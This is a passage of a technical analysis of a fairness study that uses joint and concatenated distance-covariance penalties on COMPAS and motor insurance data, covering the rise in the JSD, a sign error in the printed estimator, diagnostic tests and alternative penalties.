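Lee and colleagues attribute a small rise in the JSD to the association between ethnicity and age. On the COMPAS data, the JSD fell steeply as λ grew, reached 0.0191 at λ = 40, and then rose to 0.0196 at λ = 80. Since the penalty included both attributes, their association can only have caused the rise through the penalty itself, so one can check the explanation against the penalty's formula.

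### How the experiment worked

The neural network receives each defendant's sex, ethnicity, age and number of prior offences, and whether the charge is a felony. It doesn't need to infer ethnicity from age, because it receives both. Its loss is cross-entropy. Lee and colleagues concede that one may not want to protect age in this setting, but they included it to show that their method can handle a continuous attribute.

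A fifth of the data was set aside for a final test, and the rest was split into about 3,500 people for training and 1,500 for validation. The network was trained with λ set to every multiple of 5 from 0 to 80, using ten random seeds at each value, and the validation results were averaged over the seeds.

This sweep used two penalties. Joint distance covariance (JdCov) adds up the dependence within every pair and larger set of variables drawn from the predictions and the attributes. Concatenated distance covariance (CCdCov) measures the dependence between the predictions and a single vector of all the attributes.

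The three age bands used for the JSD are up to 27, 28 to 37, and 38 or older. Combined with two sexes and four ethnic categories, they give 24 groups. The average group has only about 60 people in the validation set, and some have far fewer.

### What happened to fairness

The table shows averages over ten seeds. In each cell, the first number is for the model trained with JdCov and the second for the model trained with CCdCov.

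| λ | Squared error | JSD | UF | Measured JdCov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2152 | 0.1942 | 0.3439 | 0.0236 |
| 10 | 0.2199 / 0.2169 | 0.0286 / 0.0499 | 0.1323 / 0.2226 | 0.0063 / 0.0071 |
| 20 | 0.2223 / 0.2193 | 0.0213 / 0.0324 | 0.0957 / 0.1664 | 0.0060 / 0.0063 |
| 40 | 0.2242 / 0.2215 | 0.0191 / 0.0237 | 0.0772 / 0.1195 | 0.0060 / 0.0061 |
| 60 | 0.2254 / 0.2228 | 0.0194 / 0.0217 | 0.0719 / 0.0986 | 0.0061 / 0.0060 |
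| 80 | 0.2265 / 0.2239 | 0.0196 / 0.0212 | 0.0708 / 0.0880 | 0.0061 / 0.0060 |

(The paper reports a "ranked probability score", which for a yes-or-no outcome is the same as the squared error.)

Under JdCov, the JSD had fallen by 85% at λ = 10. The later rise of 0.0005 is about 0.3% of the total improvement, and UF kept falling throughout. The highest late JSD under JdCov, 0.0196, is still below the lowest JSD under CCdCov, 0.0212. At λ = 20, JdCov had almost the same JSD as CCdCov at λ = 80, with a smaller squared error.

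Lee and colleagues conclude that CCdCov is more stable at high λ and may be preferable there. The table is not a good test of this, because the same λ gives a stronger correction under JdCov. Judged by squared error, the correction under CCdCov at λ = 80 is about as strong as under JdCov at λ = 40. The JSD under JdCov rose only beyond that strength, which the sweep did not reach for CCdCov. The CCdCov curve was also nearly flat by the end of the sweep, so it might have risen at higher λ too.

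It's also unclear whether the rise is real. The paper gives averages over ten seeds but not the spread between them. For the average rise of 0.0005 between λ = 40 and λ = 80 to be at least two standard errors above zero, the per-seed differences in JSD would need a standard deviation below about 0.0008, or 4% of the JSD. Han and colleagues found much larger relative variation in fairness on COMPAS, though they varied the data split as well as the starting weights. If fairness had stopped changing by λ = 40 and the noise was independent, the three tabulated values from λ = 40 onward would still come out in rising order one time in six.

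The rise did not affect the models Lee and colleagues finally chose, which used λ = 10 for JdCov and λ = 25 for CCdCov. On the test set, accuracy fell from 66.3% without a penalty to 64.6% with JdCov and 63.2% with CCdCov.

### JdCov term by term

JdCov is easiest to understand by starting with two people and one variable. Let $x$ and $x'$ be their values, and let $X$ and $X'$ be the values of two people drawn at random. Chakraborty and Zhang, who devised JdCov, define

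$$U(x,x')=E|x-X'|+E|X-x'|-|x-x'|-E|X-X'|.$$

This is positive when the two people are closer together than one would expect from how far each typically is from everyone else. For any set of variables, one multiplies their $U$ values and averages over pairs of people:

$$\mathrm{dCov}^2(X_1,\dots,X_k)=E\Big[\prod_{i=1}^k U_i(X_i,X_i')\Big].$$

For two variables, this is the ordinary squared distance covariance. For three or more, it measures a joint pattern that the smaller sets don't account for. JdCov adds up these terms for every set of at least two variables. Chakraborty and Zhang allow different weights for sets of different sizes, and Lee and colleagues weight them all equally. The sum then has a compact form:

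$$\mathrm{JdCov}^2=E\Big[\prod_{i=1}^d\big(1+U_i(X_i,X_i')\big)\Big]-1.$$

With $d$ variables, the penalty has $2^d-d-1$ terms. The COMPAS penalty has four variables (the predictions, sex, ethnicity and age), so it has 11 terms, seven of which involve the predictions.

| Size of set | Terms with the predictions | Terms without the predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Two | Predictions and sex; predictions and ethnicity; predictions and age | Sex and ethnicity; sex and age; ethnicity and age |
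| Three | Predictions and each of the three pairs of attributes | Sex, ethnicity and age |
| Four | Predictions and all three attributes | None |

The larger sets are meant to detect fairness gerrymandering. In the earlier example, young men and older women get a prediction of 0.6 and everyone else gets 0.4. These predictions have zero distance covariance with sex alone or age alone, but the three-way term is 0.025 (with sex and age coded as 0 and 1).

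### Can the predictions remove every term they are in?

Lee and colleagues accept that the terms without the predictions are harmless, because they are constant during training. They argue that when the attributes are associated, the larger sets that include the predictions will retain some dependence whatever the model predicts. Training at a high λ then keeps penalising dependence it can't remove, which they expect to cause "numerical instability".

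The formula contradicts this. Chakraborty and Zhang point out that a three-way term is zero whenever one of the variables is independent of the other two taken together. The same reasoning works for the four-way term. If the predictions are independent of all the attributes jointly, the average of the product splits in two:

$$E\Big[U_{\hat Y}\prod_k U_{S_k}\Big]=E\big[U_{\hat Y}\big]\;E\Big[\prod_k U_{S_k}\Big]=0,$$

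because $U_{\hat Y}$ averages zero over random pairs of people. The second factor can be as large as it likes. A model that satisfies joint demographic parity therefore removes all seven terms, however closely ethnicity and age are associated.

The converse also holds. None of the seven terms can be negative, so their sum is zero only if each term is zero. If the pairwise terms are zero, the predictions are independent of each attribute. If the three-way terms are also zero, the predictions are independent of each pair of attributes jointly, and if the four-way term is zero too, they are independent of all three jointly. So the lowest possible value of JdCov is the constant part, and a model reaches it exactly when it satisfies joint demographic parity.

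I can see only one way to make the authors' argument work, and it requires a different penalty.

The diagram in Lee and colleagues includes the dependence between ethnicity and the combination of predictions and sex. If sex and ethnicity are associated, that combination will depend on ethnicity whatever the model predicts. JdCov doesn't contain this quantity, because its three-way term leaves out whatever the pairwise associations already account for.

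The counted example, in which minority membership and youth are associated, shows the difference. With three variables, JdCov has four terms.

| Term | Original scores | Difference between scores halved | Same score for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score and ethnicity | 0.0030 | 0.0015 | 0 |
| Score and age | 0.0750 | 0.0375 | 0 |
| Score, ethnicity and age | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ethnicity and age | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
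| JdCov | 0.0880 | 0.0490 | 0.0100 |

JdCov stops at 0.01 and can't reach zero. That remainder involves only the attributes, so it doesn't push the scores in any direction.

The COMPAS results fit this account. Measured JdCov levelled off at about 0.0060 under both penalties, even though CCdCov has no terms for the associations among attributes. If the remainder came from a conflict between the JdCov penalty and the predictions, we would not expect models trained with CCdCov to level off at the same value. The remainder also depends on which people are in the sample. On the test set, measured JdCov was lower, at 0.0040 for the chosen JdCov model and 0.0043 for the CCdCov model.

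A constant doesn't affect the proof that the training penalty never rises with λ, because it cancels in the comparison between two models. It also doesn't change the gradient or the curvature, which the AdaHessian optimiser uses to choose its steps.

The constant could matter indirectly, through the stopping rule. At λ = 80, a constant of 0.006 adds 0.48 to the objective, which is large next to the cross-entropy of 0.69 for a model that always predicts 0.5. If training stops when the whole objective no longer improves by some percentage, the constant makes every improvement a smaller percentage of the total and may end training too soon. Lee and colleagues don't say which quantity their stopping rule uses.

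The association between ethnicity and age can also affect how the disparities change on the way to parity. While the predictions are still unfair, the association changes the size of the larger terms and therefore how strongly the penalty acts on each disparity. One disparity can then grow for a while as the total shrinks, as in the linear model with two penalised attributes. This explanation is different from dependence that training can't remove, and it requires disparities of suitable sizes and directions as well as an association.

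### Predicted risk that rises with age

An appendix reports a more worrying result than the small rise in JSD. Without a penalty, predicted risk falls with age. When Lee and colleagues strengthened the JdCov penalty, predicted risk began to rise with age in some groups defined by sex and ethnicity. They suggest that the larger terms in JdCov may have drawn training away from the disparities that matter, and again mention numerical instability as a possible cause.

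The paper doesn't report this problem for CCdCov. Raising its λ from 25 to 60 made the curves flatter at most ages, although disparities remained among the youngest and oldest defendants. The squared error was 0.2225 for CCdCov at λ = 60 and 0.2214 for the more strongly penalised JdCov model, so a harsher correction doesn't explain the difference. This is the best evidence in the paper that something specific to JdCov went wrong.

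The linear model gives a rough idea of whether the association between ethnicity and age could reverse the age pattern. Suppose both attributes are inputs and the penalty is the sum of their squared covariances with the predictions. Let $\beta_1$ be the original gap between ethnic groups at a given age and $\beta_2$ the original gap between young and old within an ethnic group, both positive. The penalty multiplies these coefficients by $(I+\lambda K)^{-1}$, so the age gap within ethnic groups changes sign at high λ only if

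$$k_{12}\,\beta_1>k_{11}\,\beta_2.$$

In the counted example, $k_{12}/k_{11}$ is 0.2, so the ethnic gap would have to be more than five times the age gap. That seems unlikely for COMPAS, where the unpenalised predictions for African-American men fall sharply with age. A neural network with a distance covariance penalty can behave differently, but the association alone doesn't seem to be enough.

Small groups are another plausible cause. Only 71 people in the training data are over 65, and five of them are men in the "Other" ethnic category. Lee and colleagues tried duplicating people in rare combinations of age, sex and ethnicity until each combination had at least 30 entries. With JdCov at λ = 10, this flattened the age curves for most groups, though a hump remained for African-American women. The squared error rose from 0.2203 to 0.2347.

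The improvement doesn't show that small groups were the cause, because duplicating the rare combinations also changes the association between ethnicity and age, and the model with duplicates used the original λ of 10 instead of the higher value at which the problem appeared.

### A reversed sign in the printed formula

The formula that Lee and colleagues print for estimating JdCov gives every entry of the estimated $U$ the opposite sign from the original formula, which could matter. Chakraborty and Zhang add the two people's average distances from everyone else, then subtract the distance between the two people and the overall average. Lee and colleagues start with the distance between the two people, subtract each person's average and add the overall average.

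The minus signs cancel in a product of two or four entries but not in a product of three, so the printed formula subtracts the three-way terms instead of adding them.

Using the printed version of JdCov as the penalty would reward fairness gerrymandering. In the example with predictions of 0.6 and 0.4, JdCov should be 0.025, but the printed version gives −0.025, and widening the gap between the predictions lowers it further. Suppose all four groups reoffend at a rate of 50%. With cross-entropy loss and λ = 10, a model that predicts 0.84 for young men and older women and 0.16 for everyone else would have a lower total loss than one that correctly predicts 0.5 for everyone.

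It is unknown whether the code has the same error. According to the paper, its penalties use the matrix with the reversed sign. However, the code can't follow the printed formula exactly, because that formula also subtracts the wrong constant and would give JdCov values near 1 instead of 0.006. AGI Lab's *Beyond pairwise correlation*, a later notebook that reruns the motor insurance example, loads the JdCov function from a separate file and doesn't show how it works.

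The results are mixed evidence on whether the penalty rewards gaps between subgroups. UF kept falling up to λ = 80, which is hard to explain if the penalty strongly rewards these gaps. The incentive would be weaker in COMPAS than in the example, however, because the groups are very unequal in size. Risk also rose with age in some groups but not in others, which is the kind of pattern a reversed three-way term would encourage.

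### Other explanations for the rise in JSD

Lee and colleagues use this explanation for a similar irregularity under CCdCov, where the validation value of the penalty didn't fall steadily between λ = 20 and λ = 80. They point out that CCdCov can reach zero in theory and that training doesn't optimise it on the validation data. The same reasoning applies to the part of JdCov that isn't constant. At the mild penalties they finally chose, JSD was about as low on the test data as on the training data, so there was little overfitting. They don't report training values for the higher penalties, where the rise occurred.

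Some of the remaining JSD is probably noise from chance differences between groups. With 24 groups and 1,500 people, the approximation from the previous section gives a perfectly fair model an average JSD of 0.015 if the predictions occupy three bins and 0.023 if they occupy four. The observed JSD, 0.019, is between these. The paper doesn't give the number of bins, and the approximation is rough for such small groups. Still, a slight change in the spread of the predictions could move the JSD by more than 0.0005 without any change in fairness.

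However, noise can't explain all of the remaining UF. If UF uses the same 24 groups, a perfectly fair model would average about 0.015, well below the 0.071 at λ = 80, so the groups' average predictions still differed.

The sweep kept the training settings that worked best without a penalty. When Lee and colleagues later tuned the network again with their chosen penalties, the learning rate rose from 0.0014 to 0.01 for both, and the batch size for JdCov doubled from 512 to 1,024. The original settings may therefore have suited penalised training poorly even at λ = 10, and perhaps more poorly at λ = 80.

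Small batches also add noise. A batch of 512 has about 21 people per group on average, and the estimated terms scatter around zero even for a fair model. Chakraborty and Zhang leave open how biased the estimates of the larger terms are in general. Under joint demographic parity, though, the terms that involve the predictions average exactly zero, because every way of matching predictions to people is equally likely and the centred entries for the predictions sum to zero. Since noise can make the estimate negative in a particular batch, training can fit chance patterns that lower it below zero.

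The network receives age on a scale from 0 (18 years) to 1 (96 years), so two defendants aged 25 and 45 are only 0.26 apart. A man and a woman are 1 apart, and members of two different ethnic groups are 1.41 apart because of how the data encode ethnicity. If the penalty uses the same scale, it gives age differences little weight. In the insurance example, AGI Lab takes the attributes for the penalty from the processed inputs, which suggests that the penalty does use this scale. With age in years, the penalty's term for predictions and age would be 78 times as large.

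The JSD has no such scale, since it treats the three age bands as separate groups, like the ethnic categories. A change in the predictions that slightly reduces the ethnic disparity and increases the age disparity could therefore lower the penalty but raise the JSD. The association between ethnicity and age might contribute to this, but the choice of units would matter at least as much.

### The motor insurance comparison

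Lee and colleagues contrast COMPAS with their motor insurance data, in which sex and region show no sign of association. For the insurance data, the JSD under JdCov fell from 0.0289 without a penalty to 0.0061 at λ = 10, 0.0012 at λ = 40 and 0.0005 at λ = 120, where it stayed up to λ = 150, and it never rose in the published table. Their explanation predicts this, but the two experiments differ in many other ways.

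| | COMPAS | Motor insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Validation sample | About 1,500 people | About 24,000 policies |
| Outcome | Reoffending, yes or no | Number of claims |
| Protected attributes | Sex, ethnicity, age | Sex, region |
| Does the model receive them? | Yes | No |
| Test of association | p ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁴⁶ (ethnicity and age) | p = 0.597 |
| Groups in the JSD | 24 | 20 |
| Terms in JdCov | 11 | 4 |
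| JSD without a penalty | 0.1942 | 0.0289 |

Any of these differences could affect the shape of the curve. With the same number of occupied bins, the smaller sample alone makes the JSD that chance produces for a perfectly fair model about 19 times as high in the COMPAS validation set. The insurance results also have no measure of spread. AGI Lab reran the example with only one seed and one λ for each penalty, so its notebook provides no further evidence about the shape of the curve.

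The insurance data also contain a version of the remainder that Lee and colleagues blame for the instability. On the validation set, measured JdCov fell from 0.00148 to 0.00030 and levelled off, while CCdCov fell to 0.000015. The remainder was about a fifth of the starting JdCov, compared with a quarter in COMPAS, yet the JSD never rose. This evidence is only suggestive, because the network learns from the training data, where the remainder must have been much smaller. The final model's JdCov on the full training set was just 0.00006.

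## Tests that identify the cause

Lee and colleagues' published figures fit several explanations for the rise in JSD. A developer with the data and the trained models can narrow these explanations down. The first checks below need no new training, and the last requires changing the data and repeating the sweep.

### How strongly the attributes are associated

A p-value depends on the sample size, so a developer should also compute an effect size. For the Kruskal–Wallis test, dividing the test statistic by one less than the number of people gives the share of the variation in age ranks that lies between ethnic groups. Lee and colleagues' p-value for COMPAS corresponds to a statistic of about 213. With roughly 6,000 defendants, that share is about 4%, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.2. The counted example has the same correlation, which was far too weak for a correction on ethnicity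 to make the model fair on age.

In the motor insurance data, the chi-squared result for sex and region corresponds to a Cramér's V of about 0.009, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1. Chance alone would produce a value about that large in 100,000 policies.

Rank tests can miss associations because they mainly compare typical ages. If one ethnic group has more very young and very old members than another, the typical ages can match even though age helps predict ethnicity. Distance correlation, which is distance covariance rescaled to have a maximum of 1, also detects such differences in spread.

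The penalty acts through the parts of the attributes that the inputs can predict, so a developer also needs the matrix $K$ from the linear analysis. The developer can estimate $K$ by predicting each attribute from the model's inputs and computing the covariances of these predictions on people whose data was not used for fitting, because predictions look more accurate than they are on the data used to fit them.

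For COMPAS this step adds little, because the network receives sex, ethnicity and age directly. It matters more for the insurance model, which receives neither sex nor region but does receive population density and occupation, which has a "housewife" category. If housewives are more common in rural areas, the guesses of sex and region will be correlated even though the attributes are not.

The formula $(I+\lambda K)^{-1}d$ roughly forecasts each disparity's curve from $K$ and the starting disparities $d$. If the forecast has no hump, the association is less likely to explain a hump in the real curve.

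### Two permutation tests

A permutation test checks for dependence by comparing the real data with shuffled copies. Lee and colleagues describe two versions, which test different hypotheses.

**Shuffling rows together.** The developer computes the distance covariance $T_0$ between the predictions and the full set of attributes. They then reassign the attribute rows to people at random. A row that says "woman, Hispanic, 34" stays intact but moves to someone else's prediction. This breaks any link between predictions and attributes while preserving the association between ethnicity and age. After $R$ shuffles with results $T^{(1)},\dots,T^{(R)}$, the p-value is

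$$p=\frac{1+\#\{r:T^{(r)}\ge T_0\}}{1+R}.$$

A small p-value is evidence against joint demographic parity. (The formula in the paper counts only shuffles with $T^{(r)}>T_0$. If a model gives everyone the same prediction, every $T$ is zero, and that version returns the smallest possible p-value for a perfectly fair model. Counting ties fixes this.)

In this test, the developer shuffles sex, ethnicity and age independently of one another and uses joint distance covariance (JdCov) as the statistic. The shuffling breaks the associations among the attributes as well as their association with the predictions, so the null hypothesis is that the predictions and all the attributes are mutually independent. When ethnicity and age are associated, that hypothesis is false whatever the model predicts.

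Suppose that all 200 people in the counted example get a score of 0.45. The model is perfectly fair, but separate shuffling gives a p-value of about 0.007 because minority members are younger. The small p-value comes from this age difference in the population and provides no information about the model.

Lee and colleagues write that they have no reliable way to separate unfairness from dependence among the attributes. But a permutation test can use JdCov as its statistic and shuffle each row's attributes together. The terms that involve only the attributes are then identical in every shuffle, so they cancel in the comparison. One can also compute JdCov for the attributes alone and subtract it from the full JdCov. This leaves the sum of the terms that involve the predictions, which is zero for a fair model.

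Both final COMPAS models had p-values close to zero on the tests Lee and colleagues ran. For the joint parity tests, this is evidence of real remaining dependence, which is unsurprising given the mild penalties they chose. The mutual independence test would probably have rejected independence even without that dependence.

Sample size affects whether a dependence is statistically significant. Lee and colleagues also describe a faster chi-squared test, which rejects independence at the 5% level when the sample size times the squared distance correlation exceeds 3.84. The cutoff for the squared correlation is 0.003 for the roughly 1,200 people in the COMPAS test set and 0.0002 for 20,000 insurance policies, so the same slight dependence can be significant in the insurance data but not in COMPAS. AGI Lab similarly warns that the large number of predictions in its insurance notebook makes a significant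 result likely.

Shuffling rows together can also help estimate the noise in other fairness measures. If the developer computes the JSD after each shuffle, the average is the JSD that a fair model with the same predictions, bins and group sizes would have by chance. This is more accurate than the approximate formula used earlier. It would show how much of the COMPAS model's JSD of 0.019 is noise, and whether that noise changed between λ = 40 and λ = 80.

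### Small subgroups and age bands

The JSD weights each group by its size, so real unfairness towards a small group adds little to it. By the earlier approximation, however, noise from each group adds about the same amount to a fair model's JSD, whatever the group's size, because smaller groups have larger chance differences but smaller weights. Including many tiny groups in the measure therefore adds a lot of noise and little information about unfairness.

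When a group is small, one person can noticeably change the JSD. Suppose a group has five members in a validation set of 1,500, and all five fall in a bin that holds 10% of everyone. If one of them moves to a bin that holds 30%, the JSD falls by about 0.0024. That is nearly five times the average rise that Lee and colleagues reported for COMPAS, although averaging over ten seeds would shrink the effect of a change in one run.

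Some groups are too small for the penalty to help. The COMPAS data contain fewer than 20 Hispanic men of any given age, and those aged 83 appear only in the validation set. The model predicted a reoffending rate of zero for older Hispanic men. Duplicating people in the training data didn't change that, because duplication can't add missing ages.

Besides hiding differences within a band, wide age bands can make an age effect look like an ethnic one. Suppose predicted risk falls by 0.005 for every year of age and doesn't depend on ethnicity. If minority members of the oldest band average 45 years and majority members average 51, the minority's average prediction is 0.03 higher within the band. A developer who believes the band has controlled for age will attribute this difference to ethnicity.

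An analyst can check for these problems by recomputing the measure with different edges for the age bands, merging or dropping the smallest groups, and comparing the result with a distance covariance that uses age in years. A rise that appears with only one set of bands is probably an artefact.

### Probes

A probe is a small model trained to predict a protected attribute from another model's outputs. The developer trains one probe on the outputs from before the penalty was applied and another on the outputs from after, then tests both on people who weren't in the probes' training data. If the outputs satisfy parity, a probe should be no more accurate than always guessing the largest group.

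The result depends on the type of probe. In the counted example, a probe can predict ethnicity from the original scores with 60% accuracy, compared with 50% for blind guessing. After the simple correction that equalises the group averages, the accuracy of a logistic regression falls to 50%, which makes the model look fair, but a decision tree reaches 100% because no score occurs in both ethnic groups. A flexible probe is therefore safer, though it needs enough data to avoid overfitting.

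Probes can also help show whether age is standing in for ethnicity. The developer retrains the ethnicity probe within groups of people of the same age. In the counted example, the original scores are identical for everyone of the same age, so the probe does no better than guessing the larger ethnic group. All the information about ethnicity therefore came through age. With the corrected scores, the probe identifies everyone's ethnicity within each age group, so the correction has added information about ethnicity that doesn't come from age. With real data, the age groups must be narrow, for the reason given above.

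A probe on the network's internal layers, like the one Lohaus and colleagues used, tests whether the network infers the protected attribute, whereas parity is measured only from the network's predictions.

### Tracing a disparity to particular variables

Once a probe has found information about ethnicity, the developer may want to know which inputs carry it. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, look for intermediate calculations inside a model that are both associated with a protected attribute and influential. Their measure of association between a calculation's result $X$ and a protected attribute $Z$ is

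$$d(X,Z)=1-\frac{H(X\mid Z)+H(Z\mid X)}{H(X,Z)},$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is 0 if the two are independent and 1 if each determines the other. Influence is the probability that the model's output changes when one person's value of $X$ is replaced by a random other person's.

The algorithm checks every sub-expression of the model and reports those that exceed chosen thresholds on both measures. A person must then judge whether each reported use is acceptable. A companion paper, *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), also describes how to remove unacceptable uses from a trained model.

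This method can find proxies that tests on outputs miss. Datta and colleagues describe a bank that uses zip codes to favour white applicants, then hides this by also making offers to people who are unlikely to accept. The offers are not associated with race, but the model still contains a calculation that predicts race and affects decisions. A fairness penalty can produce the same result, because the best correction often involves guessing the protected attribute.

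The thresholds matter a lot when protected attributes are only moderately associated. In the counted example, age has an influence of 0.5 on the original score, but its association with ethnicity is only 0.015. A developer who reports only strong associations will miss age, even though it produces the entire ethnic gap. The method also needs access to the model's internals, and it can miss many weak proxies that are influential only together. Datta and colleagues implemented it for models such as decision trees and logistic regression, so applying it to the COMPAS neural network would take further work.

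Lindholm and colleagues, in their work on sensitivity-based measures, instead start from prices that avoid proxy discrimination. Such a price has the form $c+\sum_d v_d\,\mu(X,d)$, where the weights $v_d$ are not negative, add up to at most 1 and are the same for every customer. Their measure, PD, is the share of a price's variance that the closest price of this form can't reproduce:

$$\mathrm{PD}(\pi)=\frac{\min_{c,v}E\big[\big(\pi(X)-c-\sum_d v_d\,\mu(X,d)\big)^2\big]}{\operatorname{Var}(\pi(X))}.$$

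In the earlier insurance example, PD is 0.25 for the price $\tfrac12+2X$ and zero for $1+X$, although both prices have the same UF. Lindholm and colleagues use Shapley values to divide PD among the inputs, averaging how much each input adds over every order in which the inputs could be added. On a real insurance dataset with ethnicity as the protected attribute, they found substantial proxy discrimination affecting one ethnic group and identified the variables behind it.

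The counted example shows why PD and UF should be read together. The relevant version is the one in which the model receives age and district, with ethnicity treated here as the only protected attribute.

| | Before the ethnicity correction | After it |
|---|---|---|
| UF by ethnicity | 0.04 | 0 |
| PD | 0 | 0.106 |
| Part of PD due to district | 0 | 0.105 |
| Part of PD due to age | 0 | 0.001 |

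The correction removes the gap between ethnic averages by using district as a proxy for ethnicity. PD detects this proxy use and attributes nearly all of it to district. Before the correction, age alone produced the gap, but PD was zero because age predicts reoffending in its own right. PD is therefore unsuitable for finding which input causes a violation of demographic parity.

*Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) separates a price's sensitivity to each of several protected attributes from its total sensitivity. Prices made insensitive to one attribute at a time still had some total sensitivity, so a developer should check the total as well.

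*Auditing for Demographic Bias in Opaque Rankings* (Ferrara, Abrate and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for developers or auditors who have only a ranking of people and no access to the model. The method removes the parts of the ranking and the protected attributes that the legitimate inputs can explain, then computes the distance correlation between the remainders. To test significance, it repeatedly generates artificial protected attributes that have a realistic relationship with the inputs but no further link to the ranking.

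Ferrara and colleagues test whether the ranking is independent of ethnicity, both overall and after accounting for the inputs. If the ranking depends on ethnicity overall but not after accounting for the inputs, they conclude that ethnicity influences the ranking through the inputs. If the dependence remains, they conclude that ethnicity influences the ranking directly.

That conclusion can be wrong if another protected attribute is missing from the inputs. Suppose a ranking uses only age, and an auditor tests it for ethnic disparities without including age. The inputs don't explain the disparities, so the auditor attributes them to the direct influence of ethnicity. If the auditor adds age, the unexplained disparities disappear. Running the audit both ways therefore tests whether age accounts for them. The causal labels still need care because the method assumes that nothing causes the protected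 attributes, which rules out a common cause of their association.

When Ferrara and colleagues replaced the protected attribute with random noise, the method raised fewer false alarms than two of its rivals. On COMPAS, it was less good at detecting real influence. They also built rankings from a mixture of legitimate and protected information, and every method they tested reported no influence when the weight on the protected part was small, up to about one half. They call this correct, but a ranking with any weight above zero uses protected information, so a pass is weak evidence of fairness.

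### Reading the curves

The checks so far examine one model at a time. To explain a curve that changes direction, the developer needs several quantities at every λ:

- the penalty on the full training set and on the validation set
- the disparity for each attribute separately
- the disparity among subgroups
- the spread of each quantity over random seeds.

The table matches common patterns to the causes discussed earlier.

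| Pattern as λ grows | Likely cause | What to try next |
|---|---|---|
| The training penalty rises for most seeds | Training stops short of the best model | Train for longer or retune the learning rate |
| The training penalty falls but the validation penalty rises | The model fits chance features of the training set | Use more data or a simpler model |
| Both penalties fall, and one attribute's disparity rises while another's falls | The penalty trades one disparity for another | Compare with the forecast from $K$ and extend the sweep |
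| Both penalties and every single-attribute disparity fall, but the subgroup disparity rises | Fairness gerrymandering, or noise in small groups | Shuffle the rows and change the age bands |
| UF rises while the variance of group averages falls | The total variance is shrinking faster | Report the two variances separately |
| The direction differs from seed to seed | Random variation | Run more seeds |

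Extending the sweep is a useful check on the trade between disparities, because in the linear model such a rise is only temporary.

There is also a direct test for failed training. The developer takes the model trained at λ = 40 and computes its objective on the training data with λ set to 80. If this is lower than the objective of the model trained at λ = 80, the later run missed a better solution that was available to it. No association between protected attributes can excuse that. (The COMPAS network uses dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, so the comparison should use the same dropout settings.)

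The published COMPAS results may reflect such a failure. On the validation set, the JdCov model had a lower squared error and a slightly lower JdCov at λ = 40 than at λ = 80. If the loss and penalty on the training data were also both lower at λ = 40, at least some of the runs at λ = 80 must have stopped before reaching the minimum. The validation figures aren't enough to tell whether this happened, partly because the difference in JdCov is only 0.0001 and may be mostly rounding. Lee and colleagues also don't report each attribute's disparity at these penalties, so it's unclear which row of the table applies.

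### Changing the data

The most direct test of whether an association matters is to remove it and repeat the sweep. The developer resamples people with weights

$$w(s_1,s_2)=\frac{P(s_1)\,P(s_2)}{P(s_1,s_2)},$$

which makes the two attributes independent while preserving the share of each group. In the counted example, young minority members and old majority members get a weight of 0.83, and everyone else gets 1.25. Each of the four combinations then has the equivalent of 50 people. If the fairness curve becomes monotone after resampling, the association may have caused the problem. If it keeps its shape, the association probably didn't.

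A straighter curve is not conclusive, because resampling also changes the disparities that the penalty has to correct. In the counted example, age was the only source of the ethnic gap, so resampling closes that gap completely before training begins. The curve could straighten because less correction is needed. Resampling also adds noise by giving some people large weights, and it uses age bands, so some association remains within each band. A useful control is to shuffle the same weights among people at random and run the sweep with those.

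Lee and colleagues did not run this test. In their closest experiment, they duplicated people in rare combinations of age, sex and ethnicity until each combination had 30 entries. No age had as many as 20 Hispanic men to begin with, so every age represented among them ended up with equal weight. Similar duplication in other small groups would have made their age distributions more alike and probably weakened the association. But the experiment used only one λ for each penalty, so it provides no evidence about the shape of the curve.

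The reverse experiment may be more informative. The insurance data are much larger, and sex and region are close to independent, so a developer could resample the data to create an association about as strong as the one in COMPAS. They could do this twice, first concentrating men in the regions with the most claims and then in the regions with the fewest. Lee and colleagues' explanation depends on the strength of the association, so it predicts instability both times. In the linear model, the direction also matters, so the two curves should differ.

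Two further experiments would test dataset size and the stopping rule as causes. Repeating the insurance experiment on a random sample of about 5,000 policies would show whether a dataset the size of COMPAS is enough to make the curve irregular without any added association. Subtracting the attribute-only part of JdCov from the COMPAS penalty would leave the gradients unchanged, so if the curve changed by more than the ordinary variation between runs, the stopping rule would be the likely cause.

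These tests would take little work or computing time. Lee and colleagues have published their code, and they report that training and evaluation took about five hours for COMPAS and seven for the insurance data, not counting the initial tuning.

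## Penalties and corrections for several dependent attributes

If the tests suggest that the penalty is the cause, the developer can replace it. The alternatives differ in which disparities they detect and how well they work when attributes are associated.

### Adding up separate penalties

The simplest approach is to compute a distance covariance for each attribute and add the results:

$$\psi=\sum_k \lambda_k\,\mathrm{dCov}^2(\hat Y,S_k).$$

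This sum has no terms for associations among the attributes, and each attribute can have its own penalty strength. But it is zero for any model that satisfies parity on each attribute separately, so it misses differences between combinations of attributes.

A standard example uses two independent attributes $X$ and $Y$, both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let the prediction be $Z=\operatorname{sign}(XY)$, which is 1 if $X$ and $Y$ have the same sign and −1 otherwise. Knowing $X$ alone doesn't help to guess $Z$, because $Y$ is equally likely to be positive or negative. Knowing $Y$ alone doesn't help either, for the same reason. Together, $X$ and $Y$ determine $Z$. The squared distance covariance is 0 between $Z$ and $X$, 0 between $Z$ and $Y$, and about 0.05 between $Z$ and the pair. The summed penalty is therefore zero even though the prediction depends only on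 the protected attributes.

This is an extreme case of the fairness gerrymandering that Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) warned about in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. A developer can check every combination of a few attributes, but the search becomes difficult when there are many. The paper proves that finding an unfairly treated subgroup within a family of subgroups is essentially as hard as finding a rule in that family that predicts the model's decisions slightly better than chance. No known method does this efficiently in every case.

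The blind spot doesn't always matter in practice. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared a summed penalty with methods that target subgroups directly. The summed penalty reduced subgroup gaps about as well as those methods on the Adult dataset with four protected attributes and on a Dutch census dataset with two, but it did worse on a set of online comments with 24 subgroups.

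### Concatenated distance covariance

Lee and colleagues rejected the summed penalty because of this blind spot. Their alternative, CCdCov, puts each person's protected attributes into one vector and measures the distance covariance between the predictions and that vector. The distance between two people is then

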